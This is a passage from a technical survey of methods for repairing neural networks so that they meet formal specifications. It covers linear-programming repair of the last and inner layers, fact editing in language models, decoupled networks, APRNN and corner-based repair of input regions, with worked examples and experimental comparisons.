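| 50 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 18 s | 0.0282 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 40 s | 0.0151 |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 | 104 s | 0.0195 |
| 300 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 | 179 s | 0.0157 |

(The errors before repair in the runs with every fiftieth sample were almost the same.)

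With 300 features and every tenth sample, the error more than doubled but remained small, equivalent to a typical deviation of about 0.035 from the correct command. With only ten features, the typical deviation was about 0.66, which makes the controller useless even though it passes the safety check. Ten weights are too few to satisfy the new constraints and still fit the data.

Using fewer training samples also made the results worse. When the LP included only every hundredth sample (three out of 320), the solver could not repair controllers with 200 to 300 features on any of the 18 datasets. It reported that the problem was ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny rounding errors could change the answer greatly. Three samples and a handful of constraints are probably too few to determine hundreds of weights.

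Guidotti and colleagues' mathematical guarantee that the repaired controller is safe holds only at the points they checked. Between neighbouring points, the command could still fall below a_max. Adding a margin at the sampled points could close these gaps. The slope of a sum of cosines has an upper limit that is easy to compute from the weights, and if the command exceeds a_max at every sampled point by at least that limit times half the spacing, it cannot fall below a_max between them. LP-Repair does not include such a margin. Even with one, the guarantee would cover only the lines, and real muscle readings will rarely lie exactly on them.

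### Hard constraints and slack variables

Any solution the solver returns must satisfy every hard constraint. If all the constraints are hard, a solution also proves that the repair set is now correct, apart from rounding. But hard constraints can contradict one another. In the two-feature example, suppose that (1, 2) must be A, while (1, 1.5) and (1, 3) must both stay B. The vector (1, 2) equals two thirds of (1, 1.5) plus one third of (1, 3). Because the scores are linear, B's lead on (1, 2) is the same weighted average of its leads on the other two inputs, so if B leads on both of those, it also leads on (1, 2). No weights in the last layer can satisfy all three constraints, and an LP solver will establish this. Changing an earlier layer might still work, since it could move the three feature vectors off their common line.

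Such contradictions never occur if the feature vectors, each with a 1 appended to account for the bias, are linearly independent, because some choice of weights then gives every input any desired scores. With p features, this can hold for at most p + 1 inputs. For larger repair sets, whether a solution exists depends on the data. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who repair language classifiers in *WARP*, argue that the last layer becomes overconstrained as the repair set grows, so they change the layer before it. One of their classifiers has 768 features and two labels, with 105 sentences to correct and 800 to preserve. These 905 inputs exceed the 769 that the independence condition could cover.

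The alternative is to let the solver miss some of the targets and charge it for doing so. Each repair input gets a slack variable ξ ≥ 0, which lowers the margin it has to reach:

(ŵ_l − ŵ_j) · v + b̂_l − b̂_j ≥ m − ξ

The objective gains a penalty of λ times the sum of the slack variables. If every constraint has slack, the problem always has a solution, because a large enough ξ satisfies any inequality. But the network's output may still be wrong for an input whose ξ exceeds m, so finding a solution no longer means that the repair succeeded.

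The contradictory example shows that allowing slack can damage the network without repairing the input. The two B inputs keep hard constraints, again with a margin of 0.1 and no biases, while (1, 2) is allowed slack. For any λ above 5, the best solution makes B win by 0.1 on all three inputs. This leaves (1, 2) wrong, and the network now answers B for every input whose first feature is positive. A smaller λ would do less damage but also leave (1, 2) wrong.

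Many methods combine hard constraints with constraints that allow slack. In LP-Repair, the constraints on unsafe points are hard, and δ gives some slack to the centres of the action data. Hsu and colleagues allow slack on the sentences to be corrected but not on those to be preserved, so their problem can still be infeasible. They solve it repeatedly, for up to 300 rounds, until every corrected sentence has the full margin in the actual network. Meeting this condition restores the guarantee for the repair set.

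### One-layer edits in language models

Researchers who correct individual facts in large language models solve a closely related convex problem. Each block of such a model contains two linear layers with an activation function between them, and the edit changes W, the weight matrix of the second one. Given the prompt "The president of the United States is", the editing method records the vector k that enters W at the last word of the subject, "States". It then uses gradient descent to search for a vector m that would lead the model to the desired answer if W produced it at that point. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, write the edit that should turn k into m as

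minimise Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the new facts, and the second covers vectors from ordinary text, for which the output of W should stay the same. The layers before W are frozen, so every k is a constant and the problem is convex, as in last-layer repair. With squared errors and no inequalities it does not even need a solver, because there is a formula for the answer:

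Δ = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λ K₀ K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the vectors kᵢ, the columns of K₀ are the vectors to be preserved, and the columns of R are the planned changes mᵢ − Wkᵢ.

Squared errors act like slack, so the edit usually falls short of its target. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) shows that a single edit changes the output by only a fraction ρ / (1 + ρ) of the planned change, where ρ is larger when k points in a direction that is rare among the preserved vectors. At ρ = 9 the edit achieves 90% of the planned change, and at ρ = 1 only half. On one standard set of facts, the 95th percentile of ρ was almost 49 times the 5th. Editing methods often spread the change over several layers to get closer to the target, but this introduces other errors, because a change made in an early layer has partly changed direction by the time it reaches the last edited layer.

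Some editing methods also use hard constraints. ROME, an early method, requires (W + Δ)k = m exactly (*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, 2025). AlphaEdit, a later method, makes preservation the hard constraint instead, allowing only changes with Δkⱼ = 0 for all the preserved vectors. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that these vectors typically span the whole space, in which case only Δ = 0 satisfies the constraint and no edit is possible. AlphaEdit therefore ignores directions in which the preserved vectors have little weight. The resulting small disturbances add up, and over 2,000 successive edits to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model they often exceeded those of MEMIT, a method with soft preservation.

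Even an exact solution would not prove anything about the model's answers, because the constraint applies to a hidden vector at one word and not to the output, which is what a specification covers. The other words of the prompt also pass through the changed matrix, so the conditions under which gradient descent found m no longer quite hold. Hsu and colleagues therefore class these editing methods as heuristics without formal guarantees.

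*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way of making edits one at a time that, for a single layer and apart from rounding, gives the same result as solving for all of them together. After 10,000 edits to the model Qwen3-8B, 91.3% of the edited prompts produced the new answer, but only 49% of paraphrases did. This is a strong result for so many edits, since older methods usually break down after hundreds or a few thousand, but nearly 9% of the edits still failed on the prompts they were meant to correct.

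Such scores also depend on a lenient test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, applied single edits to questions that a Llama model had answered wrongly. In the usual test, which supplies the correct earlier words of the answer at each step and cuts the output to the right length, ROME scored 95.5% and MEMIT 92.9%. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, they scored 58.5% and 55.2%. (The average over all six methods was 38.5%, but this includes two that store facts in added components and did much worse.)

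The objective also doesn't specify when the new answer would be wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed a model's answer to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" from French to English. The edited model also answered "English" when the prompt ended in "is not". All nine methods they tested failed on negated prompts in all four datasets. A formal specification could include the negated prompt and require "English" to score lower than some other word, but the least-squares problem contains no scores to constrain in this way.

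## Repairing an inner layer by convex optimisation

When no change to the last layer satisfies the specification, a change to an earlier layer still may. But then units that switch on and off lie between the unknown weights and the outputs, so the outputs are no longer linear in those weights.

### Why inner layers are harder

A weight that leads into a ReLU unit has two effects. It sets the value that the unit passes on while it is on, and it helps to determine for which inputs the unit is on at all. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a network that has one input and three hidden units. One of the units is on only for negative inputs, so for positive inputs the network computes

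N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The output falls from 0 to −1 as x rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at −1. Raising the weight in the second term, so that x − 1 becomes 2x − 1, raises the output at x = 1.5 from −1 to 0.5. But the unit now also switches on at x = 0.5 instead of 1, so the outputs between 0.5 and 1 change too.

If the input stays fixed and the weight varies, the output follows one straight line until the unit switches, and a different one afterwards. So the set of weights that satisfy a specification may not be convex. Suppose two hidden units receive the numbers a and c, and their outputs must add up to at least 1. Both a = 1, c = −1 and a = −1, c = 1 satisfy this. At the midpoint, both units receive 0 and their outputs add up to 0, which violates the specification.

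Sotoudeh and Thakur, like Tao and colleagues, describe the repair of even a single layer as NP-hard and cite Goldberger and colleagues for it. But Goldberger and colleagues translate single-layer repair into verification, which shows only that repair is no harder than verification. A short argument shows the converse, that repair is at least as hard. Suppose we want to know whether some list of numbers z, all between 0 and 1, makes a network M give a forbidden output. We can put a new layer in front of M and feed it the constant input 1. The weights of this layer can produce any non-negative z, so "repairing" it until M gives the forbidden output, while keeping every number in z at most 1, is the same as finding a counterexample for M. A fast method that could repair any layer of any network would therefore also be a fast verifier, and verification is NP-complete.

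Repairing several layers at once also introduces products of unknown weights. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* how much harder such products can make a problem. The task there is to decide whether a network can produce a given output for some input and some parameters within given tolerances. Even without activation functions, this is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which most researchers believe is harder than any problem in NP.

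### Exact methods

As in last-layer repair, the numbers that reach the repaired layer are constants, so the only unknowns are the changes to its weights. Goldberger and colleagues build a new network that takes these changes as inputs and produces the same output as the repaired network. A verifier can then determine whether any changes between −δ and δ give the right label, and a binary search over δ finds the smallest repair.

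Their example network has two inputs, two hidden units, two labels and no biases. On the input (3, 4), the hidden units receive −5 and 2, so only the second is on. The score of label 1 is the first unit's output minus the second's, which is −2, and label 2 has the opposite score, 2. Suppose label 1 should win by 0.2 and only the four first-layer weights may change, each by at most δ. The first unit then receives at most −5 + 7δ. Label 1 can win by that margin only if this unit outputs at least 0.1, so δ must be at least 5.1 / 7, about 0.729. The binary search would find a repair at δ = 1, none at 0.5, another at 0.75, and so on, converging on this value.

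Gradient descent on the same four weights would fail. It would lower the second unit's input until that unit switched off too. Both scores would then be 0 and the gradient would vanish, with the first unit still far from switching on.

The exact approach scales poorly because each repair input needs its own copy of the new network, and verification time can grow exponentially with network size. Goldberger and colleagues proposed splitting a network into smaller ones and changing one layer in each. Refaeli and Katz developed a tool for repairing several layers this way in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

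Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, encode the whole repair problem as a logical formula and use a satisfiability solver to search for values that make it true. The formula is true if some choice of weights gives the right output for every input in a region. This approach can handle any specification the solver's logic can express, and allows products of weights from different layers. But the running time of the underlying algorithm can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Cohen and Stricman could repair networks with up to a few hundred parameters, whereas a single collision-avoidance network has about 13,000.

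Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, write single-layer repair as a mixed-integer quadratic programme. This is a quadratic programme in which some variables may take only whole values. Here, a variable s records whether a unit is on (1) or off (0). If the unit receives z, and C is a number larger than any |z| that can occur, four linear inequalities force its output h to equal ReLU(z):

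h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ C·s, h ≤ z + C·(1 − s)

The constraints give h = z when s = 1 and h = 0 when s = 0. The objective is the original training loss, so the repair also protects accuracy directly. But the programme needs a separate s for every affected unit on every input, so a hundred units and a hundred inputs require 10,000 such variables. In the worst case, the solver has to search through their combinations. Majd and colleagues demonstrated the method on small problems, including a classifier and a controller.

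### Decoupled networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this search by separating the two effects of a weight. Their decoupled network contains two copies of the original. The activation copy runs as usual and determines which units are on. The value copy computes the output. Each of its units passes its input along, even if negative, when the corresponding unit in the activation copy is on, and outputs 0 when that unit is off.

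The same idea works for smooth activation functions. If a unit receives z_a in the activation copy and z_v in the value copy, the value unit outputs

σ(z_a) + σ′(z_a) · (z_v − z_a)

where σ is the activation function and σ′ its slope. In other words, the value unit replaces the curve by its tangent at z_a. For σ = tanh and z_a = −1, the tangent has height −0.762 and slope 0.42. A value unit that receives −0.5 then outputs −0.552, although tanh(−0.5) is −0.462. As long as the copies have the same weights, z_v equals z_a everywhere and the decoupled network computes exactly the same function as the original.

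Repair changes one layer of the value copy and leaves the activation copy alone. For a given input, all the units' states or tangents therefore stay fixed. The repaired layer also receives constant inputs, so its output is linear in its weights. Every later layer applies fixed weights and fixed straight lines, which preserve this linearity. For a list Δ of changes to the layer, the new output is exactly

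N′(x; Δ) = N(x) + J_x Δ

J_x is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight, and standard training software can compute it. The formula holds here for weight changes of any size, whereas in an ordinary network it is only an approximation for small changes.

The repair algorithm takes a network, a layer and a finite repair set, and then works as follows:

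1. Copy the network's weights into an activation copy and a value copy.
2. For each repair input x, compute N(x) and J_x.
3. Write the condition on the output as linear inequalities, and replace the output by N(x) + J_x Δ.
4. Solve an LP for the Δ with the smallest ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ norm that satisfies all these inequalities.
5. If there is a solution, add Δ to the chosen layer of the value copy. Otherwise report that this layer has no repair.

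In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, N(0.5) = −0.5 has to move into the range from −1 to −0.8, and N(1.5) = −1 into the range from −0.2 to 0. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights of the three hidden units, and Δ₄ the change to the third unit's bias. The first unit is off on both inputs, so Δ₁ has no effect. The third is off on 0.5 and on at 1.5. This gives

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

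The first condition requires Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. But raising Δ₂ to 0.6 lowers the output on 1.5 to −1.9, so the other two changes have to add 1.7 to it. Each unit of Δ₃ adds 1.5, and each unit of Δ₄ adds only 1. The smallest ℓ₁ repair therefore leaves the bias unchanged and sets Δ₃ to 1.7 / 1.5, or about 1.133. The new outputs are −0.8 and −0.2. Minimising the ℓ∞ norm instead would spread the change, with Δ₂ = 0.6 and both Δ₃ and Δ₄ equal to 0.68.

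Both new outputs lie exactly on the edge of their permitted ranges, as is typical of LP solutions, so in practice the constraints need a small margin to allow for rounding. Wurm argues that choosing weights from a finite grid is a different problem from searching over all real numbers, and that a repair tool should make clear which problem it solves.

Since the formula for N′ is exact, any solution of the LP satisfies the specification on the whole repair set with the smallest possible change to that layer of the value copy. Apart from the extra variables for the norm, the LP has one unknown per weight in the layer and one constraint per inequality in the specification, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time. This is consistent with the NP-hardness of single-layer repair because the decoupled network is different from the original. For the same reason, a proof that the LP has no solution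 rules out only repairs to the chosen layer of the value copy. Changing another layer may still work, and the algorithm can try all layers in parallel. In an ImageNet experiment with 752 images, it found repairs for seven of ten layers, proved that two had none and ran out of time on one.

The new weights generally do not work in an ordinary network. With the changes from the example, an ordinary network would compute

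N(x) = −ReLU(1.6x) + ReLU(2.133x − 1)

On the input 0.5, its third unit receives 0.067 and switches on. The output is therefore −0.733 instead of −0.8, which violates the specification. The decoupled network avoids this because its activation copy still has the old weights and keeps the unit off.

However, the decoupled network's output jumps at x = 1. The third unit still switches on there, but in the value copy it now starts at 1.133 instead of 0, so the output rises from −1.6 just below x = 1 to −0.467 just above it. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump. Such jumps are a concern for local robustness because two almost identical inputs on either side of a boundary can receive quite different scores.

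The added running time is small. In a test by Tao and colleagues, a repaired digit classifier took 0.35 seconds to process 10,000 images, compared with 0.2 seconds before repair. A simple implementation doubles the storage, but an efficient one stores only the original network and the one changed layer. Compatibility with existing software is a bigger obstacle, since standard verifiers are built for ordinary networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur left converting a decoupled network back into an ordinary one to future work.

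### Keeping the original architecture

The ordinary network failed on 0.5 because its third unit switched on. An extra constraint can prevent this. If w and b are the unit's new weight and bias, the constraint is

0.5w + b ≤ 0

With this constraint in the LP, the smallest changes to the first layer are 0.6 for the second unit's weight, 1.2 for the third unit's weight and −0.1 for the third unit's bias. Their absolute values total 1.9, compared with 1.733 for the decoupled network. An ordinary network with these weights outputs −0.8 and −0.2, as required, and has no jump.

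Tao and colleagues' method, APRNN, is based on constraints of this kind. For each repair input, APRNN records which units are on and adds linear inequalities that keep every unit in its current state. Fixing the states determines whether each unit outputs zero or its input, so the network's outputs become linear in the unknown weights. This amounts to choosing every s in Majd and colleagues' programme in advance, so no search is needed. If the LP has a solution, the repaired network satisfies the specification and keeps its original architecture.

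APRNN adjusts the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. The later weights stay fixed because they multiply values that are themselves unknown, whereas biases are only added. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, repairing the second hidden layer involves 10,110 unknowns: 10,000 weights, 100 biases in that layer and 10 output biases. Each repair image adds 100 constraints on the units' states and nine to enforce the correct label. The objective combines the changes in the parameters with the changes in the outputs on the repair set, which partly compensates for parameter distance being a weak proxy for changes in behaviour.

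Tao and colleagues' two-point example shows the method at work on the small network whose outputs on −1.5 and −0.5 have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the first-layer weights, b₁, b₂ and b₃ their biases, and c the output bias. On −1.5, the first unit is on and the others are off. The constraints that keep them so are

−1.5w₁ + b₁ ≥ 0, −1.5w₂ + b₂ ≤ 0, −1.5w₃ + b₃ ≤ 0

and the output is 0.5(−1.5w₁ + b₁) + c. The input −0.5 gives the same expressions with −0.5 in place of −1.5. The difference between the two outputs is then −0.5w₁, and the specification allows it to be at most 0.2, so w₁ has to rise from −1 to at least −0.4. Both outputs are still too low at that point, by 0.3. Raising c is the cheapest way to correct this, because the output weight of 0.5 halves the effect of b₁. The result is the repair from the introduction, with w₁ = −0.4 and c = −0.2. The first unit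 receives 0.6 and 0.2 on the two inputs, so it stays on and the LP's formula for the output is correct.

The later biases can make a large difference. In Goldberger and colleagues' example, the network could output label 1 only if the first hidden unit switched on. If the states must stay fixed and only the first-layer weights may change, no repair exists, because the first unit outputs 0 and the second cannot output less than 0. With the biases of both layers free, APRNN can repair the network with a change of at most 0.233 to each parameter, less than a third of the 0.729 that the exact method needed with weights alone. The decoupled network needs changes of 0.3 without any biases, because the second unit in its value copy can pass on a negative number.

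APRNN also works on large networks. Tao and colleagues used it for four repairs, each correcting 50 images, on two ImageNet classifiers with 60 million and 144 million parameters. Each repair took between 32 and 61 minutes, whereas their implementation of the decoupled method ran out of memory on all four. On three small digit classifiers, APRNN was much faster on one (5 seconds against 187), but the decoupled method was faster on the other two. These times are only a rough comparison because the two methods did not always repair the same layer.

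### Repairs that the constraints exclude

Fixing the units' states makes the problem convex by excluding every repair in which a unit has to switch. Tao and colleagues give an example with the same small network, which outputs 0.5 for every input from 2 upwards. The new specification requires an output of at most 0.4 on the input 2.5, at least 0.5 on 3 and at most 0.5 on 3.5. All three inputs lie in one linear region. If they stay in it, the output on 3 must be the average of the outputs on 2.5 and 3.5, which is at most 0.45, so the LP has no solution.

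But lowering the second unit's bias from −2 to −2.7 and the output bias from −0.5 to −0.85 does repair the network. The second unit then switches on at 2.7 instead of 2, which puts a bend between the first two inputs. The outputs become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, as required.

APRNN can find such a repair if the user chooses different states. It can copy the states for a repair input from another input, called a reference point, instead of keeping those the repair input has in the original network. In this example, Tao and colleagues use 1.5 as the reference point for 2.5. The second unit is off on 1.5, so it must also be off on 2.5, and the LP then has a solution. It is hard to know which reference points to try, and trying every combination of states would bring back the exponential search. If a few reference points fail, a repair may still exist.

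The decoupled network cannot repair this example. Its activation copy never changes, so the three inputs stay in the same linear region whichever layer of the value copy the LP changes. Such contradictions cannot arise with a single repair input. APRNN can always repair one input, for example by keeping the weights fixed and shifting the output biases until the scores are correct.

The decoupled method uses tangents, so it can repair a finite list of inputs for a network with any differentiable activation function. APRNN needs a function with linear pieces. Hardswish, for example, is 0 for inputs below −3, equal to its input above 3, and curved in between. With Hardswish, APRNN requires every affected unit to receive at least 3 if its original input was non-negative, and at most −3 if it was negative. A unit that originally received 0.5 must therefore receive at least 3 after the repair,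 even if it played no part in the error.

This probably explains why such repairs can reduce accuracy so much. When Tao and colleagues repaired 100 foggy digits in a Hardswish network, its accuracy on clean digits fell by 25 points. With GELU, a smooth function that only approaches straight lines far from zero, accuracy fell by 42 points. A ReLU network of the same size lost 1.3 points in a similar experiment. The guarantee for the repair set still holds in the Hardswish case, but few users would accept such a large loss of accuracy.

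### Lattice networks

Another way to make inner repair convex is to start with a more convenient architecture. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, repair controllers built as two-level lattices. Such a controller computes several linear functions of its input and arranges them in groups. It takes the smallest value in each group and outputs the largest of these minima:

f(x) = max over groups j of min over i in group j of (wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

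ReLU units can compute both the minima and the maximum, so this is still a ReLU network. But the parameters now have a clear meaning, since each pair wᵢ, bᵢ describes one linear function that the controller may follow.

The repair starts from one state where the controller's action is unsafe and a separate set of states where its behaviour has been verified as safe. It must correct that action while preserving safety on the verified set. A small example shows why this involves two problems. Suppose that in the unsafe state, the functions in one group have values 2 and 5, and those in another have values 1 and 4. The minima are 2 and 1, and the controller outputs the larger, 2. If safe actions must be at least 3, raising the first function from 2 to 3 is enough. If they must be at most 0.5, lowering that function to 0.5 is not enough, because the controller then outputs the second group's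 minimum of 1. The repair must also lower a function in the second group to 0.5 or less.

The first problem is therefore to make the linear function responsible for the action produce a safe value, and the second is to make sure that this value reaches the output. Santa Cruz and colleagues found sufficient conditions for solving each and wrote them as convex optimisation problems. Because the conditions are not necessary, the method can miss a repair that exists. They tested it on a simple model of a four-wheeled car. The method does not directly apply to controllers with a different architecture, and converting such a controller could require a very large number of linear functions.

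### Comparison of the methods

The table compares what each method changes and what it means if the method finds no repair.

| Method | What may change | Network after repair | Activation functions | Meaning of "no repair found" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier or mixed-integer programme | Usually one layer | Same architecture | ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions | No repair of the permitted kind exists, if the run finishes |
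| Decoupled network | One layer of the value copy | Two copies, with possible jumps in the output | Any with a slope, for a finite repair set | That layer of the value copy has no repair |
| Fixed unit states (APRNN) | Weights of one layer, biases from that layer on | Same architecture | Functions with straight pieces | No repair exists with the chosen states, but others may work |
| Lattice network | The linear functions | Same lattice architecture | ReLU, in lattice form only | Inconclusive |

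APRNN is usually the most practical of these methods for a ReLU network that has to pass a standard verifier after repair, because it returns an ordinary network in polynomial time. The decoupled method is safer for smooth activation functions because it doesn't have to push units away from the curved part of the function.

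## From single inputs to whole regions of inputs

A specification such as φ8 or local robustness covers a whole region of inputs, but the convex repairs described so far correct only a finite list of inputs. A solver accepts only finitely many constraints, so to repair a region we need a finite set of conditions that together imply correct behaviour everywhere in it.

### Corners of linear regions

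If the network is linear on a polytope, constraints at the corners are enough. Every point x of the polytope is a weighted average of the corners pᵢ, and a linear network turns it into the same weighted average of the corners' outputs:

x = Σᵢ λᵢpᵢ implies N(x) = Σᵢ λᵢN(pᵢ), where λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1

When linear inequalities describe the permitted outputs, those outputs form a convex set, so if the outputs at all the corners are permitted, any weighted average of them is too. The corner constraints are never stricter than the specification, because the corners also belong to the polytope.

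Most regions of interest span several linear regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore cut each region of interest along the boundaries between these linear regions and apply the LP for the decoupled network to every corner of every piece. This works because the boundaries depend only on the decoupled network's activation copy, which the repair doesn't change. In an ordinary network, the repair could move the boundaries, and the corners would be in the wrong places.

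Their example uses the network from the previous section, which computes −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) for positive x. The new specification requires an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are −0.5, −1 and −1, so the network fails on everything above 0.8. The third hidden unit switches on at 1, which cuts the interval into two pieces with corners at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The point 1 needs two constraints, because the repaired output may jump there. With the same unknowns as before (Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the weights of the second and third units, Δ₄ for the third unit's bias), the outputs are

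- at 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂
- at 1, from the left: −1 − Δ₂
- at 1, from the right: −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄
- at 1.5: −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The output at 0.5 must be at most −0.4, so Δ₂ is at least −0.2. The output at 1 from the left must be at least −0.8, so Δ₂ is at most −0.2. Δ₂ must therefore be −0.2, and the other two changes can stay at zero. The four outputs become −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, and the specification holds on the whole interval. Constraints at the two ends alone would have allowed a smaller change, Δ₂ = −0.133, which gives −0.867 at 1, below the required −0.8.

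The reduction is exact, so if the LP for the corners has no solution, no change to that layer of the value copy can repair the region. But it requires a piecewise-linear activation function, since a smooth one has no linear regions to cut along. For an n-dimensional region and a network with m units, Sotoudeh and Thakur expect on the order of mⁿ pieces, and in the worst case the number is exponential. For the 300 units of a collision-avoidance network, mⁿ is 90,000 in two dimensions and more than two trillion in five. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repair only lines and flat two-dimensional slices.

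### Foggy digits and aircraft slices

The experiment with lines used a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters that correctly classified 96.5% of clean test digits but only 19.5% of foggy ones. The repair set contained lines from clean digits to their foggy versions. One hundred lines produced 16,024 corners, about 160 per line.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the LP with fine-tuning on the same number of points, sampled at random from the lines. They fine-tuned with two learning rates, chosen after a small manual search. The table gives drawdown on 10,000 clean digits and generalisation to 10,000 foggy ones, in percentage points.

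| Method | Drawdown, 10 lines | Generalisation, 10 lines | Drawdown, 100 lines | Generalisation, 100 lines | Time, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, layer 2 | 1.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s |
| LP, layer 3 (last) | 5.7 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | 56.0 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 s |

With ten lines, the LP did better than either form of fine-tuning on both measures. With a hundred, the well-tuned version of fine-tuning generalised much better than the LP, 60.0 points against 46.0 for the last-layer repair. It also had less drawdown than that repair, though the layer-2 repair preserved clean accuracy slightly better. The gap in generalisation is not very surprising, because the LP minimises the change in the weights and has no term that rewards correct answers on other foggy digits.

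Fine-tuning was far less predictable. With 50 lines and the higher learning rate, it never converged, and after 1,000 passes over the data the network's accuracy was close to chance. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried a gentler version that changed only one layer, penalised large changes and stopped early. Its drawdown was at most 1.9 percentage points, but the repaired network classified no more than 71.3% of the sampled points correctly.

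There is also no proof that the fine-tuned networks meet the specification at the points between the samples. An exact check would have been quick, since finding the linear regions along all 100 lines took about one second. It would have shown whether the better-generalising network was actually a repair.

The other experiment used the collision-avoidance network that violates φ8. The property covers a five-dimensional region, which is too large to cut up, so Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten two-dimensional slices that contained violations. φ8 permits either of two advisories, but they required each corner to receive whichever of the two had originally scored better there. This is stricter than φ8, but it makes the problem a single LP. The slices had more than 150,000 corners, and the whole repair took 21 seconds. The LP had a solution only when the last layer was repaired.

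On 5,466 other points where the original network was right, the LP-repaired network made no errors and the fine-tuned one made 650. On 5,466 further counterexamples to φ8, the LP left 290 uncorrected and fine-tuning left 216. Fine-tuning also did badly on the sampled repair points it was trained on, failing on 181 after more than an hour of training, while the original network had failed on only three. The LP was clearly better here, but its 290 remaining failures show that a proof for ten flat slices, which occupy none of the volume of a five-dimensional region, is not a proof of φ8.

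### Forcing a region to be linear

APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, handles regions of higher dimension because it does not list the linear regions. It changes the network so that each polytope in the repair set lies inside a single linear region, by requiring every unit to have the same state at all the polytope's corners. If a first-layer unit receives a non-negative number at every corner, it also receives one at every other point in the polytope, because each point is a weighted average of the corners. The same argument then applies to the next layer. The network is therefore linear on the whole polytope, so constraints on the outputs at its corners are enough to prove that the whole polytope meets the specification.

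The small network from the introduction shows why this step matters. Suppose its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 for inputs from −1.5 to −0.5, and between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the four end points gives outputs of 0.35 at 1.5 and 0.4 at 3, but 0.53 at 2, because the second hidden unit switches on there and bends the output function.

APRNN solves two LPs instead. The first moves the bend to 3, at the edge of the interval, by changing the second unit's weight from 1 to 0.75 and its bias from −2 to −2.25. It also lowers the third unit's weight to 0.333, which limits the change in the outputs. The second LP adjusts the output layer. The output then rises in a straight line from 0.1 at input 1.5 to 0.4 at input 3, and it is also correct on the other interval. In a deeper network, APRNN moves the bends away over several steps, each with its own LP. It can therefore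 change the weights of several layers without multiplying unknown weights together in any one LP.

Tao and colleagues tested this on five foggy images of the digit 8. They rotated each image from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 10, and required the network to output 8 everywhere in the polytope whose corners are that image's seven rotated versions. The repair took 59 seconds and slightly improved accuracy on clean digits. Accuracy rose from 36% to 99% on the same five images rotated in steps of one degree, and from 37% to 98% on other rotated foggy eights.

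The guarantee covers less than these figures suggest. Averaging an image of a digit rotated by 10 degrees with one of the same digit rotated by 20 gives two overlapping copies of the digit, not one copy rotated by 15, so most real rotations lie outside the polytope. Both test sets also contain only eights, so a network that answered "8" to every foggy image would score 100% on them.

Two experiments on the collision-avoidance network used full five-dimensional regions. One repaired the network on 24 small boxes that contained violations of five safety properties (φ1 to φ4 and φ8), and also required it to give the same advisory throughout each box. A five-dimensional box has only 32 corners, and the repair took 56 seconds. It corrected all 169,625 counterexamples that Tao and colleagues had set aside from outside the boxes, but made about 1.7 million (0.6%) of about 284 million safe points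 unsafe. The decoupled method, which had to work from 1,368 sampled points, corrected 93% of the counterexamples and made 0.45% of the safe points unsafe.

The more ambitious experiment covered the entire region to which the five properties apply, using 27,600 simplices (the five-dimensional equivalents of triangles, with six corners each). After 102 seconds the network provably satisfied all five properties, a much stronger result than a proof for ten slices. However, Tao and colleagues give no drawdown for this experiment, and the network may have lost much of the detail in its original advisories. Neighbouring simplices share corners, so a unit can be on in one and off in the next only if it receives exactly zero at every shared corner. This leaves the network little room to be nonlinear inside the region.

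APRNN also compared well with the decoupled method on finite lists of images. When three classifiers were repaired on 100 foggy digits, APRNN's drawdown was 1.3 to 2.7 points, against 2.1 to 9.6 for the decoupled method, and its generalisation was 19 to 32 points, against 7 to 23. On the two large ImageNet classifiers, its drawdown was at most 1.3 points. Correcting 50 foggy photographs raised accuracy on the same photographs in lighter and heavier fog by 19 points in one network and 23 in the other.

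### Why corners fail for images

Both corner methods run in time polynomial in the number of corners, but they are impractical for local robustness on images because the box around a digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

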